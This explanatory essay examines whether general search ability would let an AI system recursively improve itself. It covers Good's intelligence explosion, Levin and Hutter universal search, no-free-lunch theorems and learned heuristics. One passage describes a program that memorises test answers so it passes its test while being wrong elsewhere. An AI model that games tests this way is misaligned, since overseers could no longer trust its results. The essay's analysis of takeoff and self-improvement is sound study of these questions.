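# Does General Search Ability Let an AI System Improve Itself?

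## What is the argument that general search leads to self-improvement?

Recursive self-improvement is a hypothetical process in which an AI system makes a better version of itself, that version makes a still better one, and so on. Researchers have discussed it since the 1960s. One argument that it is possible starts from the idea that solving a problem means searching through possible answers until one passes a test. If so, a system that searched widely and cleverly enough could answer any question, including how to build a more intelligent system.

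### Search, with a safe as the example

In AI research, *search* means generating candidate solutions to a problem and keeping those that pass a test. The *solution space* is the set of all candidates a search could in principle produce. The *test* is a procedure for judging whether, or how well, a candidate solves the problem.

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, gave an illustration in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so the solution space holds 100¹⁰ combinations, and the test is whether the door opens. A burglar who tries combinations blindly will need on average about 50 billion billion tries, half the total, which would take roughly 1.6 million years at a million tries a second. Now suppose the safe is faulty, and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting. The burglar can then solve one dial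 at a time, with about 50 tries for each, and open the door after about 500.

Both safes have the same solution space and the same final test, but the faulty one leaks information during the search. The burglar has a rule for using that information, which is to turn one dial until it clicks and then leave it alone. This is a *heuristic*, a rule or learned habit for choosing which candidates to try first. It is useless on a sound safe because it depends entirely on the fault.

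Proving a theorem is less tidy, but Simon described it the same way, as a search through a maze. The mathematician starts from axioms and theorems already proved, and applies the transformations that the rules allow. A candidate is a chain of these steps, and it passes the test if every step is legal and the last line is the theorem. With ten legal moves at each point, there are ten billion chains of ten steps, so instead of trying them all, people look at each new expression for signs of progress and drop the chains that show none. When a problem looks familiar, they first try the path that worked before.

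Simon concluded that human problem solving involves nothing more than "varying mixtures of trial and error and selectivity". His examples were theorems, puzzles, chess, investments and the balancing of assembly lines. Most of those have a clear goal, so his conclusion is broader than his evidence supports.

### Turing and Good

The idea that intellectual activity consists mainly of various kinds of search goes back at least to Alan Turing's 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*. Turing compared a brain's search for a combination with some wanted property to evolution, which searches among combinations of genes with survival as the test, and to the cultural search carried out by a whole human community. He also pointed out that a great many problems have the form "find a number *n* such that…", and that finding a suitable program is one of them, because all possible programs can be numbered.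 This matters for self-improvement because a design for an AI system is, at least in large part, a program.

I. J. Good (1965), a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, argued that a sufficiently capable machine would lead to self-improvement. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and he concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

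The definition supports the first round of improvement well. If people managed to build the machine, and it designs better than people do, then it can probably design something better than itself, unless it is already at the limit of what anyone could build. Good asserts that the later rounds follow "unquestionably", but the definition doesn't settle how large the next improvement is or what it costs. He did guess at cost, saying it was fairly probable that, if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human intellect, doubling the expense would make it ultraintelligent. This assumes that gains are cheap, and he did not derive it from anything.

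Good also answered an objection from a science fiction story, in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He replied that the machine could gradually improve itself beyond recognition by acquiring new equipment. So from the beginning the idea has covered both a machine that builds a successor and a machine that upgrades itself.

### The argument in four premises

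Good included skill at machine design in his definition. The search argument is meant to reach the same conclusion from a weaker assumption. It assumes a general ability to search and derives skill at design from that. The full argument is as follows.

1. Solving a problem is finding, in some space of candidates, one that passes a test.
2. One general capacity can search any such space.
3. "Which design would be more intelligent?" is such a problem. So a system with that capacity can find a better design than its own.
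4. The better design searches better, so the process repeats.

Premise 1 is close to a definition if anything can count as a "test". To be useful, it needs a test that someone can run with reasonable effort and that picks out what they wanted. Trying a combination on a safe and running a proof checker both meet these conditions, but there is no agreed procedure for deciding which of two policies is more just. A test that is easy to run can also accept the wrong things. In *From Grind to Grasp*, Peter Sunehag (2026) gives the example of a program that stores the right answers for the inputs in its test set, so it passes the test but returns a wrong answer on some other input.

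The second premise has a trivial reading and an ambitious one. On the trivial reading, blind enumeration is enough, because it can get through any finite space eventually, although the safe would take 1.6 million years. The argument depends on the ambitious reading, which requires *general problem-solving ability*, the capacity to solve problems of many different kinds, including unfamiliar ones, within a realistic budget. A large stock of heuristics would not be enough, because listening for clicks can help open a safe but doesn't help prove a theorem. In an unfamiliar space, the system would have to discover what clues there are, if any.

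For premise 3, writing designs down as candidates is easier than testing whether one is "more intelligent". Trying a combination on a safe takes a moment, but trying a design may require building the whole system and watching it work on many different problems. A better design must also exist in the part of the space that the search can reach.

Premise 4 is the strongest, and it can fail even when the other three hold. Suppose a system tests 1,000 designs a day on fixed hardware. After one day it finds a design that is 10% better at everything, including testing designs, and switches to it, so it now tests 1,100 a day. But the easy improvements are gone. The next 10% gain takes 2,000 candidates to find, the one after that 4,000, and so on. The second round then lasts 1.8 days, the third 3.3, and the tenth about 217. This system can search any space we give it, correctly formulates the problem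 of improving its own design, and finds a better answer every time. Each version searches better than the last, yet the improvements come more and more slowly, and nothing like Good's explosion follows.

If each round needs only 5% more candidates than the one before, the result reverses and the rounds get shorter. The outcome depends on whether ability grows faster than the difficulty of the next step, and the first three premises do not establish whether it does. Economists and forecasters have built models of compounding growth around that comparison.

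The fourth premise can also fail in simpler ways. The system may reach a design that no reachable candidate beats, and stop. Or the new design may do better on the test but no better, or even worse, at designing. Yampolskiy (2015) warned in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* that an improvement in one area can bring a loss in another. The philosopher David Chalmers's "proportionality thesis", named in 2010, rules this out. It holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems, and is one of many definitions collected in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026). Even if the thesis held, the rounds would still get longer in the invented system above, which gains 10% in every round, as proportionality would suggest.

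*An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, by the pseudonymous forum writer niplav, simulates the argument in a program. Every algorithm in a space has a number for its "optimization power". The program starts at a random point, and at each step the current algorithm searches its neighbourhood and turns into the best algorithm it finds there. Stronger algorithms search wider neighbourhoods. Of 14 runs, on artificial landscapes of up to 43 million points, nine showed sudden jumps in power after the first step and five did not. In one run the power rose from 11 to 246 in three steps, then stayed at 246 in every later step that niplav printed, while the hardware kept growing.

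The nine jumps are weak evidence, because niplav borrowed the landscapes from a method for drawing mountain terrain and wrote the link between power and reach directly into the code. niplav therefore assumed the crucial part of premise 4, that a better design searches better, and the model shows what might follow from it. niplav later commented that they no longer endorsed the post very much. The run that got stuck is still informative, because it stalled even with that assumption built in.

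### Better answers, better systems and recursive gain

Much of the confusion around this argument comes from running together three kinds of success.

A language model, an AI system that produces text, can find a better answer to a question by drafting ten answers and returning the best one. The extra computation improves the answer but does not change the model.

*Self-improvement* is a lasting change that a system makes to itself or its successor to perform better. The burglar who learns to listen for clicks will also open the next faulty safe faster. Developers can make a lasting change to a language model by training it further on the best of its own worked answers, and software around the model can save a useful note or tool for later tasks.

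*Recursive gain* is more demanding because the improvement must also make the next comparable one require fewer resources, or make a larger one possible with the same resources. Our burglar would have to become better at inventing burglary techniques, which is a different skill from opening safes. Yampolskiy made much the same distinction, between improving and becoming better at improving.

Sunehag, who works at Google DeepMind, turned this into an exact criterion. Let wₜ(q) be the least work that system *t* needs to produce a successor better than itself by a margin *q*. Recursive gain occurs when the system helped to produce its successor and

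wₜ₊₁(q) < wₜ(q),

or when the successor can reach a larger margin that its producer could not reach with the same work and the same information. Sunehag reserves "recursive improvement" for a chain in which every successor shows such a gain over the system that produced it, with the evaluator and the rule for counting work held fixed throughout.

The margin is measured from the producer's own score, not from a fixed one. Suppose a system rises from 60 points to 80 on some scale. Reaching 85 is now easier, but only because 85 is five points away. The criterion is whether gaining another 20 points would take less effort than gaining the first 20 did. The answer depends on the scale, since 20 points near the top may represent a much larger improvement than 20 points in the middle. Anyone applying the criterion therefore has to defend the claim that the two improvements are comparable.

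The hypothetical system described earlier fails this test in every round. It keeps making lasting improvements to itself, but each further 10% improvement takes more work than the last.

Some searches do pass. In one of Sunehag's constructions, a procedure locates strings of 0s and 1s in an unsorted catalogue. It splits the entries by their first digit, then by the next, and keeps both piles at every split, so that a later search can start from a pile an earlier one set aside. Each round makes two more strings quick to find and takes less work than the round before. If someone undoes the first split made in a round, the next round loses its advantage, so the saving comes from the index the procedure built. The example is tiny, and the chain of improvements is finite. Sunehag also shows that the work cannot keep falling by a fixed margin forever. If an improvement first takes 1,000 steps,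 and every run takes at least one, the number of steps can fall at most 999 times. A longer run of recursive gains has to come from larger improvements or from allowing more outside information.

Fast progress alone does not establish recursive gain either. Advances can arrive sooner even while each one takes more total effort, if more people and machines join the work and share methods. Sunehag makes this point about AI development.

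### What people mean by "recursive self-improvement"

The public debate rarely distinguishes between different kinds of self-improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that labels such as "self-refine", "self-play" and "self-evolve" conflate fundamentally different goals, from having a system revise its own output to having it conduct AI research.

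People also use the term "self-improvement" to mean different things. In a 2026 note, two researchers at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, sorted its uses by strength. Some people, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply it to any feedback in which a model's abilities help improve models. Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic use it for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and they add that no such system exists yet. Cunningham also quotes Clark describing a "more prosaic" version, in which AI laboratories become more productive and the gains compound.

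These meanings do not form a simple ladder, as the invented system with its ever longer rounds makes plain.

| Meaning of "recursive self-improvement" | Who uses it | Does the slowing system qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Any feedback from ability to improvement | Karpathy, Musk | Yes |
| AI develops its successor with full autonomy | Favaro and Clark | Yes |
| Faster-than-exponential growth | Lambert | No |
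| Each successor improves further for less work, or by more for the same work | Sunehag | No |

Conversely, people in a laboratory could just as well use AI tools to work faster every year, with each speedup helping to produce the next, and never come near full autonomy. So someone who reports that recursive self-improvement has begun and someone who denies it may agree on every fact. For this reason, the METR researchers and their co-authors stopped using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term. They ask how strong the feedback is and whether it is enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning progress that keeps speeding up because each gain in ability raises the rate of further gains.

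## Can one method search for the answer to any question?

Premise 2 of the search argument requires one general capacity that can search any solution space within a realistic budget. In 1973 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin published a method that meets this requirement except for the budget. It needs no knowledge of the subject and will find a solution if one exists, as long as a computer can test whether a proposed solution works.

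### Levin's universal search

Levin's method searches through programs that might print the answer, rather than through possible answers. Hutter (2002) describes it in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* for problems where we are given *x* and must find a *y* such that g(*y*) = *x*, and where a computer can evaluate g quickly. In factoring, for example, *x* is a large number, *y* is a pair of smaller numbers, and g multiplies the pair.

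1. List all programs, written as strings of 0s and 1s.
2. Run them all in parallel on *x*, and give a program that is *l* bits long a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the computing time. A 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 of the time, and an 11-bit program gets half as much.
3. Whenever a program prints something, run the test on it. An arbitrary program can print anything, so most outputs fail.
4. Stop at the first output that passes.

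The shares must add up to no more than 1. There are 2ˡ strings of length *l*, so if every string counted as a program, the programs of any one length would use up the whole computer. The standard remedy is a programming language in which no complete program is the beginning of another. Kraft's inequality then guarantees that the shares add up to no more than 1.

Suppose the best program for the job is *l* bits long and needs *t* steps to print a correct answer, counting the time for the test. It receives one step in every 2ˡ, so it finishes by the time the whole search has taken

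2ˡ × *t*

steps. Another program may get there earlier, which only helps.

No computer can run infinitely many programs at once, so in practice the search goes in phases. In the version that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber describes, phase *i* runs each *l*-bit program for at most 2ⁱ × 2⁻ˡ steps, and the next phase starts over with double the budget. The best program finishes in the first phase whose budget, 2ⁱ, reaches 2ˡ × *t*. That budget is less than twice 2ˡ × *t*, and the budgets of all the earlier phases add up to less than this one. Starting over therefore wastes some work, but the total stays below four times the original 2ˡ × *t*.

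The factor 2ˡ does not depend on *x*, so universal search is slower than any given program by at most a constant factor. For example, if a fast factoring program exists, universal search factors numbers of every size at most a fixed number of times more slowly than that program, even if nobody has discovered it.

The constant factor, 2ˡ, makes universal search impractical. If the best program is *l* = 100 bits long, about twelve characters of ordinary text, the constant is roughly 1.27 × 10³⁰. Even if that program would finish in a microsecond, universal search could need 40 million billion years, about three million times the age of the universe. Each additional bit doubles that time, and most useful programs are far longer than 100 bits.

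Universal search can do better than blind trial on only one of Simon's two safes, the faulty one. On the sound safe, only programs that print the right combination help. Specifying one of the 100¹⁰ combinations takes about 66 bits, and there are about as many 66-bit strings as combinations, so universal search amounts to blind trial with some overhead. On the faulty safe, if programs can turn the dials and register the clicks, one candidate program turns each dial until it clicks. With 100 dials instead of 10, printing the combination would take about 664 bits, but the listening program would be barely longer than before. Universal search can therefore discover a heuristic that nobody gave it, and how long this takes depends on how many bits are needed to write the heuristic down.

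Levin search is feasible when the program it has to find is very short. Hutter mentions that Schmidhuber and others used versions of it to solve some fairly difficult machine-learning problems, such as finding simple neural networks that generalise well.

### Hutter's algorithm

Levin's method runs the test an enormous number of times, so the test has to be fast. Hutter's example of a problem without a fast test is multiplying two large matrices (tables of numbers). As far as he knew, checking the product took about as long as computing it.

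His own algorithm avoids this problem by searching for proofs. The user supplies an exact specification of the problem, such as a slow program known to be correct, and three processes share the computer. The first uses 10% of the time to go through all possible proofs in a formal system, looking for ones that show that some program *p* always gives the same answers as the specification and finishes within a stated time bound, tₚ. The second, also with 10%, calculates these time bounds for the given input and keeps track of the fastest program so far. The third uses the remaining 80% to run that program, first for one step, then two, four, eight and so on, switching whenever the second process finds a faster one.

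For every program *p* that has such a proof, the total time on input *x* is at most

5 × tₚ(*x*) + dₚ × (time to calculate tₚ(*x*)) + cₚ.

Levin's factor of 2ˡ has shrunk to 5, but the exponential growth has moved into the constants. The additive constant, cₚ, covers the time needed to reach the right proof. For a proof *L* bits long, it is about 40 × 2ᴸ⁺¹, multiplied by a further term that grows with *L*². Even a 1,000-bit proof, which would fit into 125 characters and is shorter than almost any real proof of a program's correctness, makes cₚ larger than 10³⁰². The other constant, dₚ, grows exponentially with the combined length of the program and its time bound.

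Neither constant depends on the input, so both become negligible for large enough inputs, but these are inputs on which even the best program would need something like 10³⁰² steps. Hutter calls the bounds "tremendous" and presents the result partly as a warning about mathematical notation that omits constants.

Matrix multiplication is a good illustration. The fastest method that Hutter mentions for *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about n^2.81 operations. He pointed out that if a provably faster method existed, his algorithm would match it on large matrices to within a factor of five, whether or not anyone knew of it. In autumn 2026 OpenAI found a method that takes about n^2.25 operations and proved that no method has a lower exponent, as the Czech site Root.cz reported in *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Hutter's algorithm was therefore of no practical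 use for those 24 years, even though it multiplied matrices at essentially the best possible rate of growth.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for a program that applies the same kind of proof search to its own code and rewrites itself when it can prove that the rewrite helps.

### Questions that no search settles

Some precisely stated questions have no general method of solution. Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could do this. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D itself, then loops forever if H outputs "stops" and stops if H outputs "runs forever". H would be wrong about D, so H cannot exist.

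Search can confirm that a program stops by testing whether it stops within *n* steps, for larger and larger *n*. If the program never stops, the search continues forever without reporting anything. Levin's method likewise can find a solution but can never show that none exists. Most everyday cases can still be decided, since a program that prints one word and halts obviously halts. Undecidability means that no single procedure covers all cases, and this limit applies equally to people following a fixed procedure with pencil and paper.

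Another limit on self-improvement is that some problems have no fastest program, according to a theorem of Manuel Blum's that Hutter discusses. For every program that solves such a problem, there is a much faster one. The series of improvements is therefore endless, but no program can generate it. Hutter's algorithm avoids this difficulty by ignoring every program that lacks a proof.

Universal search also cannot start on questions that lack a test, such as which policy is more just, because it has no way to reject a wrong output. Hutter says his theorem does not help at all with poorly specified problems. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, likewise restrict their theory to tasks with a checker, such as writing code that must pass given tests or proving a theorem with a proof checker. They add that in most real problems, the system must also learn from data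 what counts as success for part of the problem.

Many tasks fall in between, because the test returns a score instead of a yes or no. The scores can be used to compare candidates but don't show when to stop searching, since the best design found so far may be far worse than the best possible one. Achille and Soatto show that a good stopping rule needs a forecast of the likely gain from further effort. The question "Which design would be more intelligent?" is at best of this kind.

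### Finding an answer and checking it

On 18 March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden that was 855,597 units long on a mathematical map. Anyone with the data could check that it visited every place once and add up the distances. The proof that no shorter trip existed was finished in May 2004 and took the equivalent of about 85 years on a single computer, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026).

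Computational complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some program can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers come with evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. The question "Is there a tour of at most 900,000 units?" belongs to NP because the tour itself is the evidence. No one knows of comparably short evidence for a "no" answer, which is why the Swedish proof took so long.

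No one has proved whether P and NP are the same class. Most researchers believe they differ, as Maier (2026) notes in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*. If they do, finding a solution is sometimes far harder than checking one.

The touring problem is NP-complete, meaning that a polynomial-time program for it would yield one for every problem in NP. If any such program exists, Levin's universal search also finds tours in polynomial time, because the factor 2ˡ does not grow with the input. So if P equals NP, the method Levin published in 1973 already provides a polynomial-time solver for all these problems, though with an enormous constant factor. If P does not equal NP, *t* grows faster than any polynomial on the hardest inputs, and a more intelligent searcher could not change that.

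Results from late 2026 moved the known limits in both directions. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic published algorithms for 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem that asks whether a list of simple logical conditions can all hold at once. The algorithms are fast enough to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables.

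In November the same two companies proved that a different barrier exists. The determinant of a two-by-two matrix is *ad* − *bc*, and its permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a 13-by-13 matrix, each is a sum of more than six billion products, but the determinant has well-known shortcuts. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026) describes Anthropic's proof that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, meaning that no scheme of additions and multiplications computes it in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the matrix. Even a far better searcher would not find one. Neither result settles P versus NP.

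These hardness results concern the worst inputs of each size, which a system may seldom meet, so how far a general searcher gets depends on which problems it is given. The touring problem is NP-complete, yet researchers solved the Swedish case exactly. By June 2003 they had already shown that no tour could beat Helsgaun's by more than 69 units, less than a hundredth of one percent, which would have been close enough for a delivery company. The towns of Sweden were not arranged to make the problem difficult, whereas the makers of a good safe want every combination to be equally hard to find.

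### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that no search method is better than the others on average over all possible problems.

Their setting has a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores. A problem is a function *f* that gives every candidate a score. A search algorithm is a rule for choosing the next untried candidate in the light of the scores seen so far. Let *d* be some particular sequence of *m* scores, and let P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*) be the probability that algorithm *a* sees exactly that sequence in its first *m* tries on problem *f*. Then for any two algorithms *a* and *b*,

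Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *b*),

where both sums run over all possible functions *f*. Any measure of success that depends only on the scores seen therefore has the same average for both. A method that climbs towards higher scores finds the maximum no sooner, on average, than one that deliberately heads downhill. The comparison counts tries of new candidates only and ignores how long the algorithm takes to choose them.

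An example with three candidates, A, B and C, shows how this happens. Each candidate has the value 0 or 1, so there are eight possible functions, and the aim is to find a candidate with the value 1. One searcher tries A, then B, then C, and the other tries them in reverse order. The table shows how many tries each searcher needs.

| Values at A, B, C | Order A, B, C | Order C, B, A |
|---|---|---|
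| 0, 0, 0 | no 1 to find | no 1 to find |
| 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 11 | 11 |

Both searchers succeed on the first try in four cases, on the second in two and on the third in one. A rule that chose its second candidate based on the first result would do no better. After a 0 at A, four functions remain possible. Two of them have a 1 at B and two have a 0, and the same goes for C, so the values the searcher has seen give it no information about the ones it hasn't.

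Now suppose that values never fall from left to right. Only four functions fit: 000, 001, 011 and 111. On the three that contain a 1, the searcher that starts at C needs three tries in total and the one that starts at A needs six. On the functions this rule excludes, the searcher that starts at C needs eight and the one that starts at A needs five, which exactly cancels the advantage. But if the rule always holds, the excluded functions never come up, so the searcher that starts at C keeps its advantage.

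This is why the theorem does not rule out general ability. It averages over all possible functions, and almost all of those are patternless, like a list of coin flips. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) shows how odd that average is with an example from the related task of prediction. Someone who treated all sequences of sky colours as equally likely would have to consider a green sky tomorrow just as likely as a blue one, even after seeing a blue sky for a thousand years.

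The exact condition for a tie is also quite demanding. *A No-Free-Lunch theorem for non-uniform distributions of target functions* (Igel and Toussaint, 2004) discusses a sharpened version of the theorem, which states that all algorithms tie on every measure of success, averaged evenly over a set of functions, if and only if the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if shuffling any function's values among the candidates always gives a function that is also in the set. The rising functions above fail this condition, since shuffling 001 can give 100, which is not rising.

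The theorem does rule out search ability that needs no assumptions about the problem. Wolpert and Macready agree that real problems have structure, but they deny that structure alone favours any algorithm. If the values had fallen from left to right instead, starting at C would have been the wrong choice. A searcher has to build in the right regularity, or at least some expectation about which regularities are likely. They show that the algorithms tie again even when one averages over all the ways in which problems could be distributed.

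### Can simplicity be the assumption?

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) show in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that a system cannot avoid the need for assumptions by learning regularities from experience. Learning which regularities to expect is itself a learning problem, so the theorem applies to it too. A system that has seen a thousand rising functions can expect the next one to rise only if it already assumes that new problems resemble old ones.

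Evolution has the same limit. In their toy model, each creature in an infinite population computes a function from 19 inputs to 19 outputs and survives a day if its output is right. If the initial creatures are an even sample of all functions, the survivors after three days do no better than chance on a new input. They do better only if the starting population was uneven, for example because functions that simple circuits can compute were more common.

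So every learner or searcher needs a starting bias, and the best-known candidate for a very general one is a preference for simplicity. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed giving each program of *l* bits a weight of 2⁻ˡ, the same as its share of time in Levin's search, so patterns that a short program can produce count as more likely. Shane Legg and Hutter later based a measure of intelligence on a similar weighting.

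Ebtekar and colleagues give an example using the numbers 0 to 18. A function returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11, and the task is to predict what it returns for 0. About 288 quintillion functions fit the data, and they are split equally among the 19 possible answers. One of them is "return the input", which gives 0. Another computes *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11) and takes the remainder after division by 19, which gives 9. The simplicity bias favours "return the input" because its program is shorter.

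How short a description is depends on the language it is written in. One can design a language in which the cubic formula takes a single symbol, so critics have long objected that "simple" can mean almost anything. Ebtekar and colleagues answer by measuring length relative to everything the learner already has access to, including its software, its data and the internet. They prove that a rival predictor can do substantially better than this scheme only if the rival's code contains extra information about the data. The result is strong, but the ideal predictor is uncomputable because of the halting problem, and their analysis leaves out computing time. They also assume that what the learner has access to is relevant to what it will encounter next.

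A simplicity bias helps with search much less than with prediction. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) proves that some search algorithms beat others if simple functions are more likely. For example, a burglar who expects safe owners to choose simple combinations will try all zeros first, and will sometimes be right. But the average number of tries still grows in proportion to the size of the solution space.

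The difficulty comes from the sound safe, which Everitt and colleagues call a needle in a haystack. It is a function that is 0 everywhere except at one point. A problem with a short description can still be hard to solve: "0 except at position *k*" describes this function completely, but any order of search needs at least about half the possible tries on average to find the needle. Everitt and colleagues caution against reading too much into the bound, because the fraction of the space it guarantees can be tiny. For a search algorithm 100 bits long, that fraction is on the order of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Exponential constants weaken this negative theorem as much as they weaken Levin's positive one.

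Another question is why a preference for simple answers should suit the real world. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) observes that this preference is enough for learning where the data are simple, so how much the theorem matters in practice depends on how well real problems match the learner's bias. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) counters that calling the world simple explains little, and that part of the explanation may lie in how people classify things, collect data and build datasets. If so, success on these datasets is weaker evidence of a general ability than it looks, because some of the regularity came from the people who prepared them.

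### Where the speed comes from

Achille and Soatto start from Levin's bound, whose constant they say "can be astronomically large", and ask what learning adds. A system with a checker can succeed without learning anything. For example, it could prove a theorem by going through every possible proof, without studying mathematics. Learning shortens the search. Solomonoff had observed that experience lets a solver write shorter useful programs by reusing parts of earlier solutions, and a shorter program means a smaller factor 2ˡ.

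In their formula, the logarithm of the largest possible speed-up equals the amount of information that past data share with the solution, so each shared bit can halve the search time. If the data share 60 bits with the earlier 100-bit program, the factor falls from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2⁴⁰, and the wait from 40 million billion years to about 13 days.

Achille and Soatto also prove that the speed-up cannot exceed the complexity of the process that generated the data. In a world produced by a very short program, a solver could learn only a few bits' worth of shortcuts. This result is in tension with the appeal to simplicity, because prediction is easiest in a simple world, while a fast general solver gains most from a world with many reusable facts and methods.

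A system with enough hardware can succeed by brute force, which can make it hard to tell how much of this information it has. It can also look more capable as its hardware grows, so Achille and Soatto recommend measuring success per unit of time or computation. Sunehag likewise distinguishes "grind", success through a large amount of work, from "grasp", the performance a system can reach with a given amount of computation.

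In September 2026 OpenAI ran about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, with a smooth external force, can break down in finite time. Putting the proof into a computer-checkable form and verifying it took another 17 hours, according to Business Today's *OpenAI says it cracked 90 year old, Navier Stokes maths problem* (2026). The agents generated about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. This work was a tiny fraction of what universal search would have needed, mostly because of what the agents' model had already learned.

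A program of a few lines can in principle search every space that has a test, so the only difficulty is speed. For premise 2 to be true in the ambitious sense, a system must already hold information that makes the right programs short for the problems it will face, and it must find and use that information quickly. Universal search provides none of this information, and practical systems get much of it from learned heuristics.

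## How do real systems search spaces too large to try item by item?

In 1957 Herbert Simon, J. C. Shaw and Allen Newell built a program called the General Problem Solver (GPS). A user described the objects in a problem and the operations that could change them, and GPS applied the same strategy, *means-ends analysis*, to every problem. It compared the current situation with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked for an operation that would reduce it.

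Newell and Simon (1976) illustrate the idea with the equation AX + B = CX + D. A solver could guess numbers for X and test them. With means-ends analysis, it instead compares the equation with the form the answer should have, X = something. CX is on the wrong side, so the solver subtracts it from both sides. It then subtracts B from both sides for the same reason, and divides by (A − C). The solver never takes a wrong step, because at every point the remaining difference shows what to do next.

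Most problems offer several plausible operations at each step. With *b* choices at each of *d* steps, there are *b*ᵈ paths. A heuristic that cuts the choices from ten to five shrinks a ten-step search from ten billion paths to about 9.8 million, but a 20-step search with five choices per step still has about 95 trillion. Newell and Simon concluded that selectivity usually postpones this exponential explosion but doesn't prevent it. GPS could solve puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs from peg to peg, but it failed on realistic problems. It also needed people to supply the objects and operations. In 1976, researchers still did not know how a program could work those out for itself.

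Knowledge seemed to offer a way to search less. Newell and Simon noted that chess grandmasters seldom explore more than 100 branches, while some programs searched a million or more. They estimated that master-level play might need about 50,000 stored patterns, and they thought brute force had become a much less promising route to good chess.

### Search and learning together

Twenty-one years later, a computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, using massive, deep search. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton generalized from this and similar episodes in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He argued that building researchers' own knowledge of a subject into a system helps at first and then stops helping, while methods that can use more computation win as computation gets cheaper. He named two methods, search and learning, that seem to keep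 gaining from more computation without limit.

This doesn't make blind search practical. With ten choices at every step, a computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps deeper. Sutton credits the success in Go partly to self-play, through which programs learned to judge positions. So he disagrees with Newell and Simon mostly about where heuristics should come from. He wants systems to learn them from experience. His evidence is a handful of successes picked in hindsight, all from fields with either a clear winner or plenty of examples to learn from. It is less convincing for problems that have neither.

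*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural-network chess engine, combines the two methods in a cycle. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each legal move and predicts the game's result.

1. A tree search uses the move probabilities to decide which lines to explore, and the predictions to judge the positions it reaches.
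2. The engine plays games against itself, choosing moves by this search.
3. Training then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities match how often the search visited each move, and its predictions match how the games ended.

The next search starts from better suggestions. Over many rounds, the network learns to guess in a single pass what the search needed many steps to find.

Language models can search too. In *Inference methods for deep learning*, Isola (2024) treats several methods of getting answers from a trained model as forms of search. In best-of-N, the model drafts N answers and a test picks one. Beam search keeps several promising partial texts and extends each. Isola also includes chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

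### What a good proposal is worth

If each of a model's proposals independently passes the test with probability *q*, the model needs 1/*q* tries on average. For a burglar guessing blindly at Simon's ten-dial safe, *q* is 10⁻²⁰. A model with a *q* of 1% needs 100 tries on average, however large the solution space is. It has a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 tries and a 95% chance within 300.

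Independence is a generous assumption. If a model always solves half of its problems and never solves the other half, its average *q* is 50%, but extra tries don't help. The test also has to be accurate. If one proposal in 1,000 is right and the test wrongly accepts 1% of the bad ones, only about one in eleven accepted proposals is right.

Long tasks make *q* very small. If a solution takes 100 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, all 100 succeed with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about once in 37,650 attempts at the whole solution. If a test can check each step as soon as the model proposes it, the model only has to repeat the steps that fail. Each step then takes 1/0.9 tries on average, so the whole task takes about 111 step attempts.

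| When the test runs | Expected step attempts |
|---|---|
| Only after all 100 steps | about 3.8 million |
| After every ten steps | about 287 |
| After every step | about 111 |

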